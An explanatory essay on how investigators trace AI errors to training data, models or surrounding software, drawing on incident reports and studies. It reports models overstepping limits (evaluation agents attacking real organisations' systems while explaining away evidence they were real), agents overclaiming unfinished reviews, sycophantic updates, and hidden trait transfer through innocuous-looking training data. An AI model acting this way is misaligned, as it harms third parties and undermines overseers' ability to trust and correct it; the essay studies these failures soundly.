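θ stands for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z. ∇ means a list of slopes, one per weight. ∇L(z, θ) measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on z, which determines how training on z would change the weights. ∇f(θ) measures how a small change in each weight would affect the output. H is a table of curvatures that measures how tightly the training data as a whole constrain the weights. An example has a large influence if training on it would change weights that matter for the output and that the other examples constrain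 only loosely.

Suppose a model with one weight predicts a courier's next bill as the average of four past bills of €300, €310, €320 and €470, which is €350. If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature H is 1 and the slope of the loss for the €470 bill is 350 − 470 = −120. The output is the weight itself, so its slope is 1. The formula predicts that removing the €470 bill will change the prediction by ¼ × (−120), or −€30. Retraining on the other three bills gives €310, a change of −€40. The formula is off because one bill is a quarter of the data, and with a thousand bills it would be almost exact.

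The formula takes far too much computation to apply as written to a language model. For a model with 32 billion weights, H has about 10²¹ entries, and a separate list of 32 billion slopes must be calculated for each training text. The derivation also assumes that training brought the loss to a minimum, but developers usually stop earlier. Researchers therefore replace H with a much simpler table that ignores most interactions between weights, and calculate slopes only for a shortlist of texts, so they miss any influential text that isn't on the shortlist.

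Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, consider influence functions impractical for training data of trillions of tokens, so they search for matching text instead. Their system works with OLMo, a family of models whose training data are public. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary.

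OLMoTrace finds the longest passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the least common ones, about 23 for an answer of typical length, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely their subject matches the conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace linked the words to web pages that contain them. In another, a line of the model's working on a competition maths problem appeared verbatim in the post-training data. The model may have reproduced that line from memory rather than calculating it, but the match alone can't prove this. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output, or as evidence that it is true.

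In the bookkeeping example, the training text that most resembles the error may not be what caused it. Suppose the training data include an old email with the sentence "The March invoices come to €2,690." A search for that sentence would find the email, but deleting it would probably change nothing, because the assistant got its total by adding up the three bills it counted. The assistant learned from the labels on certain business papers to ignore statements. Those papers contain neither the sentence nor the amount, so the search would miss them, yet removing them might make the assistant include the courier's bill.

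A text can also resemble an output and help cause it, even though removing that text alone would not change the output. If thousands of pages give the date of the Space Needle, a model trained without one of them would give the same date. Investigators therefore often need to ask what would happen if they removed a whole group of texts. A group of texts can cause an error even if it contains no mistakes. The wolf photographs were all labeled correctly, and the error arose because so few of them showed wolves without snow.

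Exact matching can also miss copied computer code, because a programmer or a model can change every name without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed word. On fragments of more than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point scale that rewards ranking the true source near the top. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many unrelated programs share. A search that tolerates renaming finds copied code more reliably, but it still measures only resemblance.

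### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Reading the training data may not reveal the source of an error, even when an investigator has the right file. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The student never received the instruction about the animal, but after training it named that animal as its favourite more often than before.

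Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. It depends on LoRA, a common and inexpensive way of retraining a model. LoRA leaves an original table of weights W₀ unchanged and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA.

B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same dimensions as W₀. α sets the strength of the correction, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 needs 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Very low and very high ranks weakened the effect, and it disappeared when the researchers retrained all of the model's weights.

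The system prompt mattered as much. The table shows the percentage of the student's answers that mentioned wolves after training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. Before training, it was 8.9%. The "Qwen" prompt uses the model's real name, and the "ChatGPT" prompt calls it ChatGPT.

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
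|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student showed a strong preference only when it had the same named prompt in training and testing. A developer who trained a model with the Qwen prompt and tested it with an empty one would see little sign of the preference, while customers using the Qwen prompt would see it in half of the answers. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to the LoRA correction at the word "Qwen". The preference for cats or eagles almost vanished when they switched the correction off only at that word, and most of it returned when they applied the correction only there.

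These results make subliminal learning look less like a general danger of training one model on another's output. Preferences for some animals did not transfer at all, and no preference transferred in the Llama 3.1 model. But the results don't rule out subliminal learning in commercial products. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI does not disclose how its retraining service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the LoRA explanation applies to those models.

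The numbers caused the preference, although no search for "wolf" would have found them. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues that narrows the cause down further. The trait passes through the digits at which the teacher and student models would have made different predictions, and leaving those digits out of the training removes it. They look like any other digits, so an investigator could find them only by comparing the two models. The experiments concern simple preferences, and whether a habit such as ignoring paid bills could spread this way is an open question. However, developers use a lot of data generated by other models, so a clean-looking file is weak evidence that the data did not cause an error.

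### Who can look inside

Users of commercial assistants usually see only the answer and whatever reasoning the product displays. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined how much they miss. Young took 10,506 cases from the hint experiments in which a model chose the wrong option the hint pointed to. He searched for words related to the hint in the answer and, separately, in the "thinking" text that the model writes before it.

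In 55.4% of cases, the thinking contained words about the hint and the answer did not. Both contained them in 32.4% of cases, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best score when Young judged its full reasoning, mentioned the hint only in its thinking 92.5% of the time. A user who could read all of that model's output would usually have learned about the hint, while one who saw only the answer almost never would have.

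The method is crude because words on Young's list, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear for other reasons, especially in thinking text thousands of tokens long, and a model can refer to a hint without using any of them. Some answers may also have been wrong for reasons unrelated to the hint. Even so, the difference between 55.4% and 0.5% is too large to come from chance differences in wording.

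Beyond stated reasoning, access depends on what the developer has published.

| Type of model | Who can examine its internal activity | Who can search its training data |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, such as Claude | The developer | The developer |
| Published weights, such as Qwen | Anyone with the skills and hardware | The developer |
| Published weights and data, such as OLMo | Anyone with the skills and hardware | Anyone |

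Tools for outsiders are improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions of their tool for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more accurate version of the Jacobian lens, with public code and an online demonstration on a Qwen model. Searching training data depends mainly on permission, since OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has the full training data.

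Access to the weights can partly make up for missing training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's internal activity did better than those with other tools, and some succeeded without seeing the training data. A planted fault is easier to confirm than an accidental one, though, because someone already knows the right answer.

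The bookkeeper's assistant probably runs on a closed model. The bookkeeper can edit the courier's bill and ask again, but only the developer can look for the mechanism or the mislabelled papers. The developer may have little reason to spend weeks on a missing €310. If the error leads to a dispute, the developer would have the best evidence about its cause and might also have to pay for it.

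## How do developers tell a model's fault from a fault in the software around it?

To tell a software fault from a model fault, developers change one and leave the other alone. If the same weights work well in different software, the original software is probably at fault, while a problem that recurs when the weights are used in another product probably comes from the model. Developers sometimes publish part of their evidence in incident reports. In several of these cases, the model's weights were sound, but the surrounding software had sent requests to the wrong place, deleted text the model needed or mishandled the probabilities it computed. Companies are judging their own products in these reports, and outsiders can seldom repeat the tests.

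### Three faults in one month

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the ones it regularly receives. It began investigating late in the month and found three separate faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September, attributes all three to infrastructure, not the model.

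On 5 August, the routing software began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts, of up to a million tokens. A routine change on 29 August to how the software distributed work raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the message before, so some people got poor answers throughout a conversation while others noticed nothing.

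On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers disrupted how the model chose words, occasionally giving a high probability to fragments that should almost never have appeared. A few people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

### How the likeliest word went missing

The remaining fault also affected word selection, but users were much less likely to notice it because it could remove the best candidate instead of adding an absurd one.

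To choose each fragment of text, Claude's software ranks the possible fragments by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 99%, and picks one of those at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software should always pick the most likely fragment. The model is too large for one chip, so the software does the ranking across many chips at once.

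In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely fragment sometimes disappeared at temperature zero on Google's TPU chips. The model's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the chips work most naturally with more precise 32-bit numbers, so the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, two steps that should have picked the same fragment as most likely could pick different ones.

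A simplified, invented example shows how that can remove a fragment. Suppose one step calculates the highest probability of any fragment as 0.4010 in 32 bits and makes it the minimum for keeping a fragment. Another step stores the same fragment's probability in 16 bits, where the nearest available number is about 0.4004. This is below the minimum, so the software discards the most probable fragment.

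Anthropic added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers traced the problem to the mismatch in precision, rewrote the selection code and removed the workaround because they believed they no longer needed it. This exposed a second problem that the workaround had hidden for about eight months. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the most likely fragments, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. A compiler bug sometimes made the search return completely wrong results, and it could lose the top fragment.

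The bug appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests the chips handled together, which operations ran before or after it, and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers eventually reproduced the bug in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors. Since the code was the same, the fault had to lie in how the compiler prepared it for the TPUs. Anthropic switched to an exact search. The engineers confirmed the bug only in Claude Haiku 3.5, though complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern. They could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too.

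Suppose a bookkeeping assistant's model gives a 95% probability to a total beginning with "3" and 4% to one beginning with "2". If the software loses the "3", the software will almost certainly pick the "2", and the model will continue from there, perhaps producing €2,690. An investigator who examined only the model's internal activity would find that the model had given the correct first digit the highest probability.

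Floridi and colleagues would blame the compiler's designers for a bug of this kind. That fits the faulty search but not the mismatch in precision, which Anthropic later recognised as the expected behaviour of a compiler setting that is on by default. In that case the compiler worked as designed, but Anthropic's code relied on different behaviour.

### A slower product, a forgetful one and a terse one

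Seven months later, Anthropic traced another wave of complaints to changes in Claude Code, its programming agent, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) says that customers who used the models directly through the company's programming interface were unaffected. This suggested that the fault was in the products rather than the models, and Anthropic's investigation found three causes.

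One was Anthropic's deliberate decision on 4 March to lower the default "effort", the setting for how much the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Anthropic notified users inside the product, but many felt that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and most never changed the setting back. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

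The software had used the setting its designers chose, so nothing had malfunctioned. But effort can greatly change an agent's behaviour. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared settings on 110 programming tasks. With the same weights and software, GPT-5.5 took an average of 24.2 actions at medium effort and 43.4 at the highest setting. More actions do not always mean better work, but someone who did not know about the setting could easily think they were using a different model.

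The second cause was a bug in how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation, so each new request includes the reasons for previous steps. On 26 March, Anthropic changed the software to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Because of the bug, the software deleted it again on every later turn. A bookkeeping assistant with this bug might work out in the morning that the courier's "statement" is really an invoice, then leave it out after lunch because that reasoning has been deleted. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

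The third was an instruction Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April because Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

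### Why tests missed the faults

A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and they all fail, the score on a test of randomly sampled requests will fall by at most 0.8 percentage points. A user whose whole conversation goes to that server is affected much more. Anthropic also found that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a test that scored only the final result could miss them.

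Even a fault that affects everyone can be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 60% to 57%. A developer who tests each version on a separate random set of tasks needs about 4,200 tasks per set to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number, but a small test set will still miss many drops of this size.

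Staff may also be using a different product from their customers. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments at Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. One of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tried the public version. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

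Users' reports filled some of the gaps in testing because users worked in conditions that the tests did not cover. Specific examples were the most useful, since a stray Thai word or a reproducible lapse of memory gives engineers something to look for. Reports in bulk were harder to interpret because, in August 2025, different faults affected different models on different dates, so the complaints contradicted one another and pointed to no single cause. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

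Users are less reliable at identifying the cause. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who see an agent get worse after a software update usually blame the model. Many agents update automatically, so their users may not know that anything except the model could have changed.

### Changing one thing at a time

To measure the software's effect, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran the same Qwen model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a programming agent. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks twice. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%. Later releases used far more computing, but results did not improve significantly over time. Changes to how the software communicated with the model or managed its context were most often associated with worse results. The project's automated checks, which test whether the software runs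 properly but not how well the agent works, detected none of the declines that the researchers examined in detail.

Part of that variation is chance. The two attempts at a task had different outcomes 12.3% of the time. At that rate, the scores of 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 percentage points, and the observed span was 16. So the software probably made a real difference, but the gap between the best and worst releases exaggerates it.

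OpenAI used several such comparisons in October 2025, after complaints about its programming agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team reran its tests on successive versions of the software, on two months of prompt changes and on each type of hardware. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and OpenAI retired them. The engineers also compared the exact tokens the software sent to the model over several months. They found two extra line breaks near the list of tools, but these made no difference. A bug in word selection, which could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

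The team found no single large cause and blamed a mixture of small faults and gradual shifts in behaviour. For example, a growing share of sessions used a feature that replaces a conversation with a summary when it nears the model's length limit, and tests showed that results got worse as summaries accumulated in a session. But the investigation could still have missed a large fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes another fault, which Fitch found as a user in January 2026. By Fitch's account, it had been in Codex since 1 October, before the investigation began. Programs the agent started could run with different settings from the user's own, and Fitch writes that there was no obvious error message.

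Developers can also test the software by comparing hosts, because many companies run the same openly available models on their own machines. *Token Arena* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on 19 services, where it scored between 80.5% and 86.2% on a programming test. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts of the same model also differ in how much text they accept and how they report errors. The study did not measure the quality of answers, but a host that accepts less text could cut off the last page of a bookkeeper's upload when another host would not.

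Comparisons are harder to interpret when two changes interact. Suppose a company gives its bookkeeping assistant a new model and new software on the same weekend, and the share of wrong totals rises from 2% to 8%. Its engineers test all four combinations on the same bills:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 3% |
| New model | 2% | 8% |

The new model does not raise the error rate in the old software, and the new software raises it by only one percentage point with the old model. Most of the extra errors occur only when the new model and new software run together. For instance, the new model might follow an instruction about paid bills that the old one tended to ignore. The company can fix the problem by changing either the model or the software, so the table does not show which is at fault.

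Removing instructions one at a time can also miss errors that involve more than one instruction. Anthropic reports that the length limit in its prompt did harm in combination with other prompt changes. If two lines of a prompt each cause the same error, removing either one leaves the error in place, and engineers may wrongly conclude that neither line is at fault. With a 20-line prompt, removing each line once takes 20 tests, but removing every pair takes 190.

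### When the fault comes from training

The same methods can show that the fault is in the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, encourage their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this behavior to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

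Most of OpenAI's tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call". The trial used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as training had. Those ratings had probably encouraged flattery in training, and they also helped the model pass.

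OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then spent about a day restoring the previous model. The older weights gave users more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the new weights were the main problem. The software around the model may also have contributed, since OpenAI saw cases where the feature that remembers facts about users made the flattery worse. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's report to a good account of a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

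After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the first clue was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which worked through a system prompt. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did.

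OpenAI compared training answers that mentioned the creatures with answers that didn't, and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured those that did in 76.2% of the data sets it checked. This suggested that training contributed to the habit, although the earlier figures had seemed to point to the prompt, which asked for playful language. As training continued, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, so the habit had spread beyond the setting in which training rewarded it. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training examples reinforced the habit.

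OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users can compare how the model behaves with and without it.

Where a developer fixes a fault is a poor guide to where it began. A prompt is quick to change, so developers also use it to suppress habits that come from training. Willison (2025) quotes another example from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. When asked for an opinion, its Grok 4 model searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI attributed this to the model's reasoning but dealt with it by changing the prompts.

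### When a company blames the software

xAI has blamed surrounding software for two of Grok's most notorious failures. In May 2025, the chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation to produce a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

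The explanation is plausible, because the topic appeared suddenly and in answers where it was irrelevant. According to SpaceDaily, Grok's reply to one user included the claim that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. This matches xAI's account of the instruction but not of who approved it, and a model has no reliable way to determine who wrote its prompt. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). The company has since published Grok's prompts, so outsiders can at least read the official version.

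In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler. In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to code "upstream" of the chatbot and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". But the update included written instructions for the model. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists some of them, such as not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct and matching the tone of the post Grok was answering.

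None of the instructions listed there mentions Hitler. The update may well have triggered the posts, but the model still turned those instructions into praise for him, and another model might only have been rude. Giving the same instructions to several models would show how much Grok's own training contributed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes Musk's explanation at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which could describe the model as well as the software.

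A company has a reason to blame the software rather than the model, because it can delete a bad instruction in minutes and keep selling the same model. But blaming the software doesn't explain why nobody noticed the problem before release. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers asked xAI whether its tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs.

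### Shared fault in the 2026 test incidents

Anthropic changed its conclusion about a series of incidents in 2026. It tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which they must break into a simulated network. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises. As a result, several models broke into real organisations' systems.

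In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where "harness" means the surrounding software. It argued that people had given the models false information, and that the models had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic still thought Claude Mythos 5 had gone further than it should have, regardless of what it believed.

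By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and no longer accepted that argument. It admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. To test this better, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies rated 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The evidence was good enough to show that the systems were probably real, but the model mostly explained it away or ignored it.

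The researchers then replayed the incident from a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan. When they added signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against real systems stayed at about 45%. If a false belief that the target wasn't real had been the only cause, weakening that belief should have made the action less common. Only an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

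Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked far less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. None of the prompts had specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Unclear instructions therefore explain more of Opus 4.7's behaviour than of Mythos 5's.

Anthropic also kept the situation the same and changed the model. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But such large differences in the same situation mean that the models themselves must account for some of the behaviour.

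Part of that contribution came from Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two, one of which had practised on impossible tasks, where the only way to earn a reward was to stop. Staff found the other version more usable, and the company released it, partly because it suspected that the practice made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, more training on impossible tasks lowered the average score for biased reasoning to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic still found no single root cause.

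The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* divides the fault differently. It describes one problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four separate failures by models, because the same partner had built all the exercises. The faulty set-up explains how the models reached the internet, and Anthropic agrees that isolated machines would have prevented the incidents, but the set-up does not explain what the models did once they were online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a British government test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

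These findings depend on Anthropic's own experiments. AI graders classified most of the results, and a replay with edited evidence may not match what the model would have done in the original situation. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to its transcripts and staff so that METR can reach its own conclusions.

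## How do errors pass unnoticed through automated pipelines?

Users' complaints prompted many of the investigations into Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. In an automated pipeline, programs read most of the output, so there may be nobody to complain.

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm automates its month-end work. A file reader saves the bills that arrive by email and reads their text. One model extracts the amount from each bill, a second adds up the amounts and writes a report, and a payment program sets aside the total. One night, the file reader returns an empty page for the courier's bill. The first model passes on the three amounts it can find, the second correctly adds them up to €2,690, and the payment program sets that amount aside. Only the file reader failed, and the manager receives a tidy report that doesn't mention the empty page.

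### Errors at the handover

Ordinary software often stops when it receives the wrong kind of input. A program that adds amounts, for example, reports an error if it receives the words "file not found" instead of a number. A language model accepts any text and nearly always responds with more text. Unless its training or instructions lead it to flag the problem, it will write a fluent report about whatever it receives.

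Errors can also enter when one model writes instructions for another. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied systems in which an "orchestrator" model passes questions to an "executor" model that searches for the answer. Orchestrators added more details of their own to their instructions than single agents added to their search queries. In one case, the question was about the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5, as the orchestrator, instructed the executor to find when Lord Huron's song "The Night We Met" came out. The executor returned the correct year for the song, 2015, so testing the executor alone would not reveal the error.

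A guess can also come to be treated as fact as it passes from one agent to another. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to make the delivery of a company's server records reliable by directing a second agent to make the changes. MiniMax-M2.7 did not read the incident record, which showed that the supplier had shut down the old storage server. It decided that the old server "must still be accepting writes" and told the second agent to switch back to it. The second agent did so, then confirmed the shut-down server as the live one. The confirmation added no evidence because it relied on the same false premise. A newer model, MiniMax-M3, read more of the evidence and kept the working server.

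Even a report that a step is complete may be wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents large collections of files to review. When Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable left a review incomplete, they explicitly claimed to have done more than they had in 24 of the 43 runs where they delegated to other agents and 63 of the 85 where they did not. The agents chose whether to delegate, so the difference does not show that delegation makes claims more honest. A report of "all files reviewed" gives no signal that would trigger a later step to check the files again.

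Even a step that changes only the file format may affect a system's decisions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, gave four commercial document systems the same content in four formats, over 48,000 runs. In 41% of cases, the decision was not the same across all four formats. In one example, a system built on GPT-4o had to say which of two patients needed care first. It correctly gave the patients equal priority when their records were in plain text, but put one first, citing their jobs, when the same records were in a table. Part of the 41% may be chance, because the systems often gave inconsistent decisions on repeated runs too. But a developer who tests a pipeline with text files and then connects it to a program that exports tables can't assume the results will carry over.

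### Twenty edits to one document

Errors can accumulate when a model works on the same file many times. In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft published DELEGATE-52, a test of 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, including computer code, crystallography and music notation. Every edit was paired with another that reversed it, so the researchers did not have to write a correct answer for each task. For example, a model might split a list of transactions into one file per supplier and then, in a new session with no memory of the first, merge them back into one list. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. Software designed for each field compares the content of the two versions and ignores superficial differences in layout.

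Each document went through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and nobody corrected it in between. By the end, the best models of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of about 25% of the content. Weaker models did most of their damage by deleting content. The best models mostly left the content in place but made it wrong, which is harder to notice because the document still looks complete.

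Models did more damage to longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% of documents ten times as long. The researchers also tested four models with and without tools for running code and editing files, and all four did slightly worse with the tools.

It is tempting to predict such losses by multiplication. If a model preserves a share r of a document in each round trip, and every round trip does the same proportional damage, the share left after n round trips is

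rⁿ.

Claude 4.6 Opus preserved 94.2% after one round trip and 73.1% after ten. Simple multiplication (0.942¹⁰) predicts about 55% after ten, so it overestimates the loss.

One likely reason is that some documents are much harder for a model than others. Suppose half of all documents come through every round trip intact and the other half keep 88.4% each time. The average after one round trip is again 94.2%. After ten, the hard documents are down to about 29%, so the average is about 65% instead of 55%. The hard documents are therefore in a far worse state than the average suggests.

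The detailed results fit this explanation. Most of the damage came from occasional large failures, defined as a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip. Claude 4.6 Opus had one in the first round trip in 13.7% of runs. If the risk had been the same in every round trip and for every document, about 77% of runs would have had at least one by the end, but only 49.7% did.

A quick check can be misleading. A user who inspected the document after the first round trip would have found no large failure in 86% of runs, but about two-fifths of those runs had one later.

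### How far DELEGATE-52 applies to real work

Measuring errors by reversing every edit has drawbacks. When a document comes back damaged, the score does not show whether the first edit or its reversal caused the damage. A model can also score well after a bad edit if the edit is easy to undo. An AI grader checked 12,409 edits and judged that models had carried out only part of the instruction in 16.7% of them, so the scores may be somewhat too high. The method also excludes tasks that nobody can reverse, such as shortening a report.

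In other ways, the test is harsher than ordinary work. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls it a stress test with a simplified set-up. Commercial products can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools. The note also reports an average loss of less than 1% for Python code, compared with 19–34% across all fields for strong models. A firm therefore can't assume that a model that edits its software reliably will be as reliable with a ledger.

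Newer models have come out since the test, and although nobody seems to have published their DELEGATE-52 scores, they would probably do better. The share of content that OpenAI's models preserved rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Later tests of other kinds suggest that the problem remains. *DocOps* (2026) found in July that agents' performance fell substantially on tasks that required keeping track of a document over many steps.

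The software around a model can also limit the damage from its errors. *EditPPT* (2026) tested a system for editing slides with the model gpt-6-luna. The full system, which divided the work among five specialised agents, changed nine slides that it should have left alone, while a single agent with the same 37 tools changed 98 such slides.

### An error page becomes industry news

Document tests start with a correct file and a clear instruction, but in everyday operation a pipeline may start with a failed download or a full disk. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) analysed 22 failures in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs, with about 40 scheduled jobs that collect information, keep notes and send messages. The failures happened or came to light between April and June 2026. In every case, the automatic indicators showed nothing wrong for some time, even though the system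 had 4,286 tests and 827 additional checks. Wu reports that these periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed.

In one case, a nightly job collected material from about 290 notes and had a model look for connections. Some text copied from the web contained a malformed character. The character interrupted the program writing a request to a model, so the request arrived incomplete and the receiving software rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". Programs normally have one channel for results and another for error messages, but this one put its error messages in the results channel, so the next program saved them as findings from the notes. A model then received the error messages, with instructions to find patterns, and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that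 did not exist. Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

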